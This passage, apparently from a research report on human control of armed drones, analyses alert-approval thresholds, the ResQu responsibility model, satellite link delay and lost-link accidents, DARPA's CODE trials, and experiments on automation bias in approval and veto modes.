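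If an operator reviews the original 109 alerts and accepts 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones, the operator approves about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones, so about 45 percent of the approved alerts are right. The operator has rejected 90 false alerts, but more than half of the attacks would still hit the wrong target. If the operator instead accepts 30 percent of the false alerts, about 30 of them are approved, and the share of approved alerts that are right falls to about 21 percent. Which acceptance rate is more realistic depends partly on automation bias, which experiments can measure.

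### When to hold fire

Let p be the probability that the object is a target, C_wrong the cost of a wrongful attack and C_missed the cost of letting a real target go. An attack does harm if the object is not a target, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Holding fire is a mistake if the object is a target, so its expected cost is p × C_missed. Attacking has the lower expected cost only if

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

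The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99 percent if a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target. The careful operator in the example is at 45 percent, far below the 99 percent threshold.

Repeated checks by the operator would help. The table shows the results if each check is as good as the first and an alert stands only if the operator accepts it every time.

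| Looks by the operator | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| One | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Two | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |
| Three | 6.6 | 0.1 | 98.5% |
| Four | 5.9 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

The operator passes 99 percent only at the fourth look. By then the operator has also rejected three of the nine true alerts. Together with the one target the software missed, that means four of the ten targets escape. An operator who accepts 30 percent of false alerts at each look would need seven looks.

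Long endurance raises the threshold further. If an aircraft that can wait loses the target only one time in ten, the expected harm from holding fire falls to a tenth, and the threshold rises from 99 to 99.9 percent.

Operators may weigh possible errors differently than their commanders do. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment in which people read about a drone pilot who could either launch a strike that might kill a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. The readers held the pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it. An operator who expects that kind of blame has a reason to attack on weaker evidence.

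### Why a second look may add nothing

The table assumes that the looks are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. Four people studying the same blurred picture aren't independent in this sense, because if a shadow makes a shovel look like a rifle to one of them, it will probably look like a rifle to all four.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 false alerts come with an image that everyone misreads. In the example, the operator would then approve five false alerts however many times they looked at the images. Even if they also approved all nine true alerts, only 9 of the 14 approved alerts, or 64 percent, would be right. Looking at the same images for longer would not raise that share to 99 percent. A view from another angle, a different sensor, a report from someone on the ground, or waiting to see what the men do with the shovel could expose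 the mistake.

The software and the operator can also make the same mistakes. The 10 percent in the example is the share of false alerts that the operator accepts. False alerts are harder to tell from targets than ordinary farm trucks are, because the software has already picked out the trucks that look most like targets. An operator who wrongly accepts 10 percent of farm trucks in a training exercise will probably accept more than 10 percent of false alerts.

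*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* proves that, depending on what the human already knows, the software's output can add nothing or be worth many times what it is worth alone. In one case from the proof, the human knows nothing about the right answer but knows when the software's answer has been reversed. By the same logic, an operator who can't identify the truck but knows that the heat camera misreads engines after sunset may add more than another analyst at the same screen.

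### Why the law does not reduce to a cost ratio

A threshold calculated from the relative harm of the two errors can't serve as the legal standard, because the formula allows a valuable enough target to outweigh almost any doubt. If a commander judges that losing a particular bomb-maker would be three times as bad as killing a stranger, the threshold falls to 25 percent, and the commander could attack somebody who is probably a civilian, which the presumption of civilian status is meant to prevent.

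The formula also leaves out proportionality, which applies however certain the crew is. It compares attacking with holding fire at a single moment, but the duty to verify may require another look even after the crew has passed 99 percent certainty.

The inputs are also a problem. Nobody knows what share of the pickups on a given road are hostile, and there is no agreed way to weigh a wrongful death against a missed target. Kozlovski, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, uses the term "reasons underdetermination" for cases in which the available reasons do not settle what to do, and argues that theories of meaningful human control need to address them. If weighing these two errors is such a case, whoever sets their relative weight has already made the hardest part of the decision.

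The formula is still useful for checking a design. Anyone who thinks a wrongful attack is worse than a missed target needs an approval threshold above 50 percent, so they cannot defend a system whose operators approve alerts that are right 45 percent of the time.

### How the ResQu model measures the operator's share

The operator in the example makes a big difference by refusing about 91 of the 109 alerts, but another operator with the same authority might refuse none. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, designed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to measure how much difference an operator makes. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome.

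Their measure uses entropy, which is information theory's measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain to happen has none. If Z is the outcome (attacked or not attacked) and Y is the software's classification, the human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether an object will be attacked, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the software's classification is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the software, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the operator's choices are unrelated to its classification, because all of it remains. In the invented example, H(Z) is about 0.019 bits per object and H(Z|Y) about 0.007, so the careful operator's share is about 37 percent.

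Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imaginary weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself but involves an operator before it attacks. They assumed that 20 percent of objects are targets and that the operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the software is. Under these assumptions, the operator's share of responsibility depends mainly on how well the operator detects targets compared with the software. The share falls below 20 percent when the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 percent when both are good and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, because poor software gives the operator little useful information.

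The share rises again if the software's designers and the operator disagree about how serious each kind of error is. A designer who especially wants to avoid missed targets will set the software to flag almost anything, and a sensible operator will then trust its alerts less. When the software is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is under 10 percent if the two use similar criteria and between 40 and 50 percent if their criteria differ more than tenfold.

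Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their model assumes an operator who makes the best possible use of the software, so a low share of responsibility does not indicate laziness. The operator has formal authority over every attack but contributes little because the software is usually right.

The model treats approval mode and veto mode the same, because the operator weighs the same information in both. Douer and Meyer note that this holds only if time is ignored, which is a serious omission for veto mode. Suppose the operator in the invented example never reviews a quarter of the alerts. Wrongful attacks then fall from 10 to between 7 and 8 in approval mode, but rise to about 32 in veto mode, where attacks go ahead unless the operator stops them.

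The model also assumes that conditions are stable and that the operator and the software observe unrelated features of the object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. An operator who watches the same video as the software has less independent information, so the real share is probably lower.

### Tests of the model on people

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors. Each saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of intact items, usually shorter, or defective ones, usually longer. A red or green square showed the software's classification. The researchers controlled the students' sensitivity by changing how much the two groups overlapped in length.

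A second experiment, with 30 students, added a system that flagged far more items. In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), another 30 students did the task while a partner watched. The table gives each result when more than one experiment covered the same condition.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share |
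|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77%, 81% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46%, 43%, 49% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |
| Low | High, but flags far more items | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions of the first two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. A high correlation means that the two rise and fall together, but individual predictions can still be far off. The prediction for weak students with a strong system was 34 points too low.

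Those students overestimated their own judgement. Working with the system, they reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by copying the coloured square. They took a larger part in the decision than the model recommends, which shows that a larger human share does not guarantee better decisions.

The partners who watched noticed that the students contributed less when the system was good, but they saw a smaller difference than the students did. On a seven-point scale, the students rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one, while the partners rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. An investigator reviewing a strike is in the partners' position and may also underestimate how much less an operator contributes when the system is good.

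The participants were mostly engineering students who earned points for sorting rectangles. They saw after every choice whether they had been right, while an operator may never find out who was in the truck. Defective items made up 40 percent of the total, far above a base rate of one in a thousand. The results support the model's general pattern better than they support any particular percentage for a Reaper crew.

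Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator flushes the tank with detergent. Each tank runs empty almost five times a day, and a sensor fails only about once a month across all 30 tanks, so 99.975 percent of alerts are correct. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and going to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750.

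By the same calculation as the hold-fire rule, the operator should flush the tank whenever the probability that it is empty exceeds 87 percent. That probability stays above 99 percent even when the operator has a hunch that the tank is full. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, so the operator's ResQu share is zero.

The researchers then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. A control-room operator thought the person in the story had acted more or less correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer considered that person fully responsible. Only five people answered, but a larger body of research also finds that people readily blame humans. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)*, researchers swapped the roles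 of a human and an AI in a story about hacking bank accounts, and participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame.

### Objections to measuring responsibility this way

The ResQu measure counts any departure from the software's classification as a human contribution, whether or not it is sensible. The careful operator in the invented example approves about 17 percent of alerts. An operator who approved 17 percent at random would have the same 37 percent share, although only 8 percent of those approvals would be right. Anyone using the measure to judge a crew would also need to look at the crew's accuracy.

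The measure also gives zero to an operator who approves everything, even though they could have stopped every attack. An older model by Chockler and Halpern gives the same operator a score of 1, the maximum. It scores a person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's choice made a difference. In approval mode N is zero, because a refusal always stops the attack. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration (2024)* likewise compares what a person did with an alternative action, and applies a discount based on the expected cost of making the decision.

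Douer and Meyer set the older model aside because it deals with one known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over future events. That is a good reason to use ResQu when comparing designs, but not to excuse an operator who could have refused a particular attack and had grounds to do so.

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that the average cannot be calculated for a single past event and propose two other measures. The first compares the probability a rational person would reach from all the evidence with the probabilities implied by the software's evidence alone and by the human's evidence alone. The second scores how reasonable the chosen action was, given the expected payoffs.

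In the worked example, the software's alert alone implies a 72 percent chance that the object is a signal (the equivalent of a target). The chance is 1 percent based only on what the human sees, and 8 percent based on both. The human therefore supplied 79 percent of the information behind the decision and was fully reasonable to reject the alert, even though it was correct. This is a sensible way to judge an operator who holds fire on good evidence and turns out to be wrong.

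However, the reasonableness score depends on the exponential of the difference between payoffs, so it changes with the units. In that example, accepting the alert scores almost zero, but it scores 85 percent if the same payoffs are expressed in hundreds. Unless someone has calibrated the payoff scale against real decisions, an investigator could make the same approval look reckless or nearly reasonable by changing the units.

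The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists a causal connection as only one of at least three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, add that a person needs to understand the situation well enough. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with software that left them one, two, four or six actions to choose from. Participants with only one option felt less responsible for a crash, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

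Faas and colleagues warn that designers might therefore offer "pseudo-choices", which look like decisions but give the person no real influence. A working refuse button gives the operator a real choice in the causal sense. But an operator with ten seconds and one still image may not know enough to use it well, and no one could tell why from the ResQu share.

Finally, the model divides the outcome between an operator and a machine and leaves out everyone else. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that military robots do not act independently of people, because humans initiate, supervise and manage what they do. On that view, when the operator's share is low, other people can still be responsible for the rest. The engineer who chose the alert threshold and the commander who sent the aircraft over the farm road also helped to decide what happened to the truck.

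## Measurements and tests of communication delay and lost links

Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, but an operator's answer is useful only if it reaches the aircraft before the situation changes. Part of the time between the camera recording the pickup and the aircraft receiving an order is link delay, which is the time signals take to travel between the aircraft and the ground and be processed by equipment at both ends. The operator also needs time to study the pickup. Someone then has to get a decision from the person with the authority to approve a strike, which took the Reaper wing in Thompson's account from a few minutes to several hours.

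Engineers can shorten link delay with closer satellites and faster equipment. The other two delays depend mostly on people and procedures, although poor equipment can lengthen them too. *The Future of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in Special Operations* (Kowalski, 2017) describes a Reaper with only one radio for talking to other aircraft and troops on the ground. The radio could scan five channels, but when somebody spoke on one, the crew could not hear the other four until that person had finished.

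### How long the signal takes

When the crew is on another continent, the link usually runs through a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 km. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 km per second, and have to go up to the satellite and down again. The shortest possible delay in one direction is therefore

(2 × 35,786 km) / (299,792 km/s) ≈ 0.24 s

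Sending an image from the aircraft to the operator and a reply back takes at least 0.48 seconds if the satellite is directly overhead at both ends. If the satellite is close to the horizon at both ends, each leg is about 41,700 km long and the exchange takes 0.56 seconds.

Real delays are longer because equipment has to compress, encrypt and decode the video, and ground networks have to carry it to the crew. Published totals vary widely. *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency during Within-Visual-Range* (Thirtyacre, 2021) cites a 2005 calculation by the Dutch researcher de Vries that put the maximum at 1.672 seconds, excluding transmission across the Atlantic. The dissertation also mentions an informal report of up to 2.5 seconds on the Reaper. Thirtyacre's later article on the same research, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives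 0.25 to 1 second as typical for one direction. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, the commander of a Predator squadron cited a "six-second satellite delay", which is far above the other figures.

None of these numbers is supported by a published measurement of an aircraft in flight. Dougherty, Hill and Moore (2002) wrote in *Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena* that actual delay data were lacking, and the later public figures are calculations and recollections. A reasonable working figure for the full exchange is two seconds, which assumes the top of Thirtyacre's range in both directions.

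Satellites in low orbit are much closer, so a signal relayed by one 1,200 km up needs only about 0.008 seconds in each direction. General Atomics (2023), which makes the Reaper, flew one with a low-orbit link in December 2022 and reported "significantly" less delay but gave no figure. Whatcott, in *AATC tests enhanced intelligence gathering capabilities with MQ-9 Reaper upgrade*, quotes the manager of a 2023 test of a satellite upgrade for the Reaper, who said that the upgrade reduced "latency or time of transmission by a factor of 10".

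A shorter path alone could not cut a two-second exchange to 0.2 seconds, because processing and routing take about 1.5 seconds of it. Either the upgrade also sped up those steps, or the manager was referring only to the satellite part of the signal's journey.

### How far a truck drives in the meantime

Suppose the pickup is driving at 60 km/h, the operator takes 30 seconds to check the alert, and the request for approval takes five minutes.

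| What takes the time | Time | Distance the truck drives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal travel alone, there and back | 0.48 seconds | 8 metres |
| The whole link delay | 2 seconds | 33 metres |
| The operator's check | 30 seconds | 500 metres |
| Getting approval | 5 minutes | 5 kilometres |

A tenfold cut in link delay would save 1.8 seconds out of more than five and a half minutes. A commander who wants faster attacks would save far more time by shortening the check or the request for approval, but people make the decisions in those steps.

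The camera can follow the truck throughout the check, so the crew can keep track of it over the 500 metres. But the truck may have left an open road and entered a village, so an earlier estimate of the harm to civilians may no longer hold. The 33 metres affect aiming, because the truck is that far from where the operator's picture showed it by the time a command based on that picture reaches the aircraft.

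Dougherty and colleagues simulated the effect of communication delay on an unmanned aircraft that marks a moving vehicle with a laser while an operator on the ground steers the beam. The operator was also simulated and always pointed exactly at the vehicle on the screen, so all of the error came from the delay. The average miss grew with both the delay and the vehicle's speed, from less than 30 centimetres when the link was almost instantaneous to more than 100 metres for the fastest vehicles when the delay was several seconds. Random turns by the vehicle did not increase the average miss, but the researchers suspected that this was because the turns had cancelled out. An aircraft that keeps its laser on the vehicle by itself avoids much of this error, since the corrections do not have to come from the ground.

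Link delay also matters when something changes at the last moment. If a child runs up to the truck, the operator sees it a second late. If the operator then takes a second to react and the order to call off the attack takes another second to arrive, the total delay is three seconds, too long to save a child who appears less than three seconds before impact. The real limit is somewhat longer, because a missile also needs time to turn away.

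Link delay hardly affects the judgement of whether a parked vehicle is a lawful target. If a truck has been outside a farmhouse for an hour, a one-second-old picture is practically as good as a live one. Picture quality matters much more. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, a collection of Dutch studies on steering remote cameras, describes how a restricted link can leave the operator with coarse images, few updates and a narrow field of view.

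### Experiments on flying with a delay

Thirtyacre tested the effect of delay on dogfighting, in which both aircraft keep turning to get behind each other. Twenty-nine active-duty US fighter pilots flew a simulated aircraft in virtual reality against a computer-controlled opponent. Software delayed the effect of their control movements by one of six amounts between 0 and 1.25 seconds. Each pilot flew twice with each delay, once from a fast head-on start and once from a slower start alongside the opponent, for a total of 348 engagements. The pilots did not know which delay was in use.

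The score measured position. A pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it scored 1, and a pilot directly in front of it scored −1. Thirtyacre excluded one pilot who had lost sight of the opponent several times and sometimes hit the ground. The table gives the average scores of the other 28.

| Delay | Fast start | Slow start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.539 | 0.659 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.491 | 0.616 |
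| 0.5 seconds | 0.387 | 0.568 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.314 | 0.453 |
| 1 second | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| 1.25 seconds | 0.133 | 0.189 |

A quarter-second delay made no statistically significant difference, and the pilots often did not notice it. In the fast fights, scores levelled off between half a second and one second. Thirtyacre suggests that a pilot in a long, steady turn makes fewer of the corrections that delay disrupts. In a trial before the main experiment, three other pilots tried longer delays. At 1.5 seconds or more, they overcorrected so badly that the aircraft became difficult to control, and in several runs it hit the ground.

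The average pilot still had the better position with a 1.25-second delay, but the simulated aircraft could turn much harder than its opponent. Thirtyacre estimates that if the aircraft were equal, a pilot whose score dropped by the same amount would be on the defensive and would probably lose. The drop in score is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

The US Navy also added delay to simulated landings of the Predator and the smaller Pioneer drone to find out how much delay operators could handle. In Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing*, a Pioneer operator describes pushing the controls harder when the aircraft did not respond, then overcorrecting the other way when the commands caught up all at once. Operators crashed the simulated aircraft hundreds of times, but the article, written before the Navy had analysed the data, gives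 no threshold.

Thirtyacre also reviews experiments with slower machines. In 1963, Sheridan and Ferrell tested people operating a remote manipulator with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. The operators made a small move, waited to see the result and made another. In 2004, Bulich and colleagues found that pilots of an undersea robot could perform basic manoeuvres with a delay of 1.5 seconds but needed more time and attention. In 2018, Gorsich and colleagues found that errors in driving ground vehicles remotely rose exponentially as the delay grew from zero to one second. Other research suggests that people can learn to allow for a constant delay but struggle when it keeps changing.

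These results apply to ground targets mainly when the operator is steering something by hand. A truck is much slower than a fighter, and an aircraft circling on autopilot does not need constant corrections, but an operator who moves the camera by hand has a task more like that of the remote drivers. Moving the camera and then waiting to see the result might work on an open road, but could lose a truck that turns into a side street. Thirtyacre's pilots did not have to work out whether the opponent was hostile, so the experiment did not measure how delay affects that judgement.

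According to Creech Air Force Base's *SLR*, crews use direct radio links for manual take-off and landing because of the satellite delay. The Air Force is moving to automatic take-off and landing, in which the aircraft makes the quick corrections itself. This arrangement also suits a patrol, since software on board can keep the camera on a truck while a distant operator decides whether to attack it.

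### What happens when the link fails

Unlike a delay, a lost link prevents the operator's answer from arriving at all. Enemy jamming is one of many possible causes. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) describes a Predator that disappeared after its satellite link failed about 16 hours into a mission. The crew could not restore the link, and investigators did not find out why.

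In 2013, a faulty power converter cut off another Predator from its crew, and the aircraft spiralled into the Mediterranean, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Predators Sea Bed in the Med*. In an April 2015 accident, a Predator lost its crew's signal on the runway and attempted an automatic take-off. Friendly equipment had cluttered the radio frequencies, and U.S. Air Force investigators reported that two other ground terminals near the crew's own were using the same frequency or a very similar one.

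An aircraft that loses its link follows preloaded instructions. It typically flies a preset route, then circles or heads home while the crew tries to reconnect. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wrote that aircraft usually return to the last programmed mission.

Restoring the link can cause an accident too. In August 2023, a Reaper lost the crew's signal just after touching down and took off again, as programmed. Six seconds after lift-off, the link returned and control passed to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle from the landing. The aircraft stalled four seconds later. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, the pilot pushed the throttle fully forward seven seconds after the stall, and the aircraft hit the runway four seconds after that. A similar error could occur if an armed aircraft reconnected and acted on an old approval. Treating the approval as expired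 and asking the operator again would be safer.

A link can also fail in only one direction. If the aircraft stops receiving commands but keeps sending video, the operator may see a child climb into the truck and be unable to call off the attack. If the video fails but commands still get through, the operator can at least call off the attack. Such a command needs little bandwidth. A British air vice-marshal, quoted in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Thirteenth Report*, said that commanding an unmanned aircraft requires an almost constant link but is not a major user of bandwidth.

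Someone has to decide in advance what an armed aircraft may do when it loses its link to the crew. The most cautious choice is to have it fly home, which ends the patrol. It could also keep observing without attacking. Long endurance makes this useful, because the link may return while the aircraft still has hours of fuel, and the crew can then see where the target went.

A more permissive policy lets the aircraft attack only targets that the operator approved before the link failed, as the 2012 directive did for semi-autonomous weapons. The operator chose the target but can no longer reconsider. This matters little for a bridge, but approval to attack the pickup depends on who is in it and who is nearby, and both can change at the next farm. Dougherty and colleagues reproduce a chart from the Naval Studies Board, an advisory body, in which the acceptable age of targeting data ranges from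 days to milliseconds, depending on the type of target. Each approval therefore needs its own time limit. For a moving truck, the limit may be so short that the approval is useless once the link fails.

The most permissive policy lets the aircraft choose new targets, although nobody can approve or veto its choices while the link is down.

### DARPA's trials with communications cut off

DARPA has tested aircraft that search for and attack new targets while out of contact, but the attacks were only simulated. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes a programme (CODE) to write software that lets existing unmanned aircraft cope with limited bandwidth and interrupted communications. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), the aim was for groups of aircraft to find, track, identify and engage targets with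 minimal supervision.

The CODE programme ran a three-week series of ground and flight tests in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives, and the testers then cut off their communications and satellite navigation for long periods. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft worked together to navigate, search, and engage both planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission, behind a simulated air-defence system.

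In the final demonstration in February 2019, six small Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft flew four runs against virtual targets and threats. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. DARPA reported that the group completed its objectives even without communications or satellite navigation. It planned to hand the programme to the Navy.

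The trials are good evidence that aircraft can divide up tasks and change their plans without contact with the ground, but much weaker evidence that they would attack the right targets. DARPA's announcements give no count of correct and mistaken attacks and no comparison with a human crew. Because the targets were virtual, the software also did not have to distinguish an armed pickup from a farm truck in real conditions. The mission commander exercised human judgement, in the broad American sense, by setting objectives, but nobody on the ground could assess a target that appeared after the link went down.

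### Whether jamming makes human approval impractical

Approval mode needs a working link, and a capable enemy will try to break it. Dougherty and colleagues cite an earlier warning that a few seconds of jamming could be enough if it came while the crew was aiming or releasing a weapon. Supporters of more autonomy can argue that an aircraft that must wait for approval will be useless where its side needs it most. Jamming in Ukraine has made this a practical concern.

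One response to lost links is to build sturdier ones. Defense Advancement, a trade publication, describes a trial on the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, with a modem that switched between satellites in different orbits within seconds. The trial also used signals designed to be hard to detect or intercept. These claims come from the companies involved, and switching within seconds does not help if the enemy needs only a few seconds. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPAs Can be Modified to Operate in Contested Environments*, the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board found that most of the changes needed to adapt the Reaper to contested environments already existed. Those changes included more automation, so the finding does not show that better links alone would be enough.

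In approval mode, a short interruption only delays the attack, but in veto mode, enemy jamming may block the operator's veto and let the attack go ahead. Anyone who expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to avoid veto mode, unless they would also accept the aircraft attacking without supervision.

A commander can also approve an attack before the aircraft enters the jammed area, as armed forces have long done when launching cruise missiles at fixed targets. The commander can study a bridge or a known radar site for days, approve the strike and send an aircraft that needs no further contact, if he or she accepts the risk that civilians may arrive after the approval. A commander cannot give this advance approval for a pickup truck that nobody had seen before the link failed.

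The commander can accept missing a target like that, and the miss does little harm if the crew can find the truck again when the link returns. Missing a target is far more serious if the men are about to attack friendly troops, or if the target is a missile launcher preparing to fire at a city. In such cases, a rule that always requires approval could lead to deaths.

The jamming argument for dropping human approval is strongest in a war between states, where many targets are tanks, radars and launchers. It is much weaker for the farm road, where an enemy is less likely to have powerful jammers and the software cannot tell who is hostile. It therefore supports at most a narrow exception for urgent military targets that nobody could have approved in advance.

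Loss of contact is also a poor trigger for such an exception. The Predator that crashed into the Mediterranean lost its link because its own equipment was failing, and the one on the runway in 2015 lost it because of friendly transmitters. An aircraft programmed to choose targets whenever it lost contact could attack because of an equipment failure or friendly interference. A commander willing to let it choose targets in a jammed area should authorise that before the flight, for a particular area, period and type of target.

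## Experiments on approving, refusing and trusting machine alerts

Even with a working link, an operator will refuse or veto a mistaken attack only if they notice that something is wrong. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. An operator with this bias might approve an attack on a farm truck because the software flagged it, or overlook an armed pickup because no alert appeared.

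### One person, four aircraft and a veto

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan asked 12 people to supervise four simulated aircraft at once. Nine were Air Force officers or officer cadets, but none had operated a military drone. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets, each with a short attack window. Every participant ran two half-hour missions. The plan changed 7 times in the calmer mission and 13 times in the busier one, and some of the changes removed a target from the list. Destroying a removed target counted as a wrongful attack.

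Each participant used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version.

| What the computer did | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|
| Listed targets and times in a table | The participant |
| Showed the same information on a coloured timeline | The participant |
| Added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for delaying targets | The participant |
| Showed the timeline and carried out the attacks | The computer, unless the participant stopped it during a countdown of up to 30 seconds |

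The version in which the computer fired, a veto mode, had the best average score, and its aircraft spent the least time waiting for the participant's attention. It led to more wrongful attacks than the timeline or the suggestions did, but fewer than the table did.

Participants could score highly despite many wrongful attacks because most of the points came from destroying the right targets on time. A computer that fires whenever the rules allow rarely misses a deadline, but it also attacks targets that have been removed from the list, on schedule, unless the participant steps in. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that participants became complacent. The participants readily changed the aircraft's routes but seemed to regard arming and firing as the computer's job.

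The scoring also penalized wrongful attacks lightly. The penalty for each was 45 points, the value of an average target, so a wrongful attack counted about as heavily as a missed opportunity. If a wrongful attack were 99 times as bad as a missed target, as in the example behind the 99 percent threshold, the penalty would be 4,455 points, more than anyone could earn in a whole mission.

Neither result is firm. The 12 participants made only eight wrongful attacks out of roughly 60 chances. If the four versions were equally safe, differences at least this large would appear by chance about 88 percent of the time. For the scores, that figure is about 8 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. With three people per version, one careless participant could have changed the ranking. The pace of the mission had a clearer effect, since seven of the eight wrongful attacks happened in the busier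 mission.

Participants still made mistakes when they had to fire every weapon by hand. Those who worked from the table learned to scan it in a fixed routine, which the researchers think made them more likely to fire out of habit. They also had little time to react, because the order to spare a target usually came shortly before the attack.

The version with suggestions had the worst scores, although earlier research had led the team to expect suggestions to help. Participants tried to perfect the whole schedule and fell behind on immediate attacks. Some who relied on the timeline tried to fire because it showed an open window, then found that the aircraft was circling the wrong target. Advice can therefore distract people from the checks that would reveal a mistake.

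People in veto mode correctly cancelled 13 arming or firing actions. They used the veto button for five and removed the target from the aircraft's route for the other eight, which took more steps. A test that counted only button presses would have missed those eight interventions.

Participants in this experiment did not have to judge whether a target was hostile, because the list determined that. The wrongful attacks happened when participants failed to react to a cancellation, so the experiment is more relevant to the legal duty to call off an attack than to the decision to approve one.

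### Approval mode and imperfect advice

An earlier experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), reported in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, tested several levels of automation with people supervising simulated aircraft. According to Mitchell and colleagues, approval mode had performance advantages over both manual control and veto mode.

Mitchell and colleagues considered their version with suggestions the closest match to that approval mode, yet it came last. The two results may not conflict, because the MIT suggestions were about delaying attacks and participants could spend a long time on them, whereas answering yes or no to a single proposal is much less work. How well approval mode works probably depends on how much work it gives the person, which can't be inferred from the label "approval".

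Later Air Force experiments tested automated advice that was sometimes wrong. In one, described in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), participants planned routes for one or three aircraft with three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they spent time verifying the advice. This is the opposite of automation bias, but it removes the time saving that is often the reason for buying the software. A commander whose operators answer alerts much faster after an upgrade should ask whether they are still checking the advice.

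In another experiment, participants assigned new imaging tasks to the aircraft and then changed the routes to match. They finished both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. Similar levels also gave better results in a follow-up with more demanding work. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation will do.

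Mode errors could be dangerous on an aircraft that needs approval to attack trucks but shoots down incoming missiles unless the operator objects. An operator who is used to the aircraft waiting for approval could forget that it will fire at some targets unless told not to. The Air Force experiments involved routes and images, so they do not show how often this would happen with weapons.

The same research programme tested a way of giving people more context before a decision. When participants switched from one aircraft's camera to another's, the display either cut straight to the new picture or zoomed out to a wide computer-generated view and then back in. The zoom took several seconds but helped participants decide where to point the camera, and the results favoured letting them control the wide view themselves. Similarly, an operator who sees the farm and the road before the close-up of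 the pickup has more context than one who sees only a box around a truck.

In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) had 24 Air Force Academy cadets accept or reject images and suggested route changes. The cadets found 92 percent of the enemy tanks in the images, whether they were supervising three aircraft or five. They took 6.1 seconds to answer a suggested route with three aircraft and 7.7 seconds with five.

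The cadets' rule was to reject any route that passed through a threat area or crossed another aircraft's path, and accept the rest. An operator can apply a rule that simple in seven seconds, but no comparable rule exists for deciding whether a man with a rifle is an insurgent or a guard. Nelson and colleagues recommend testing with real operators and more realistic tasks.

### Finding targets with and without alerts

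The Air Force Research Laboratory tested alerts more directly. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments, one of which compared people with and without software that marked possible targets. Eighteen participants watched one, two or four simulated drone videos, each showing 250 parked vehicles. Ten of the vehicles were targets, all sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open.

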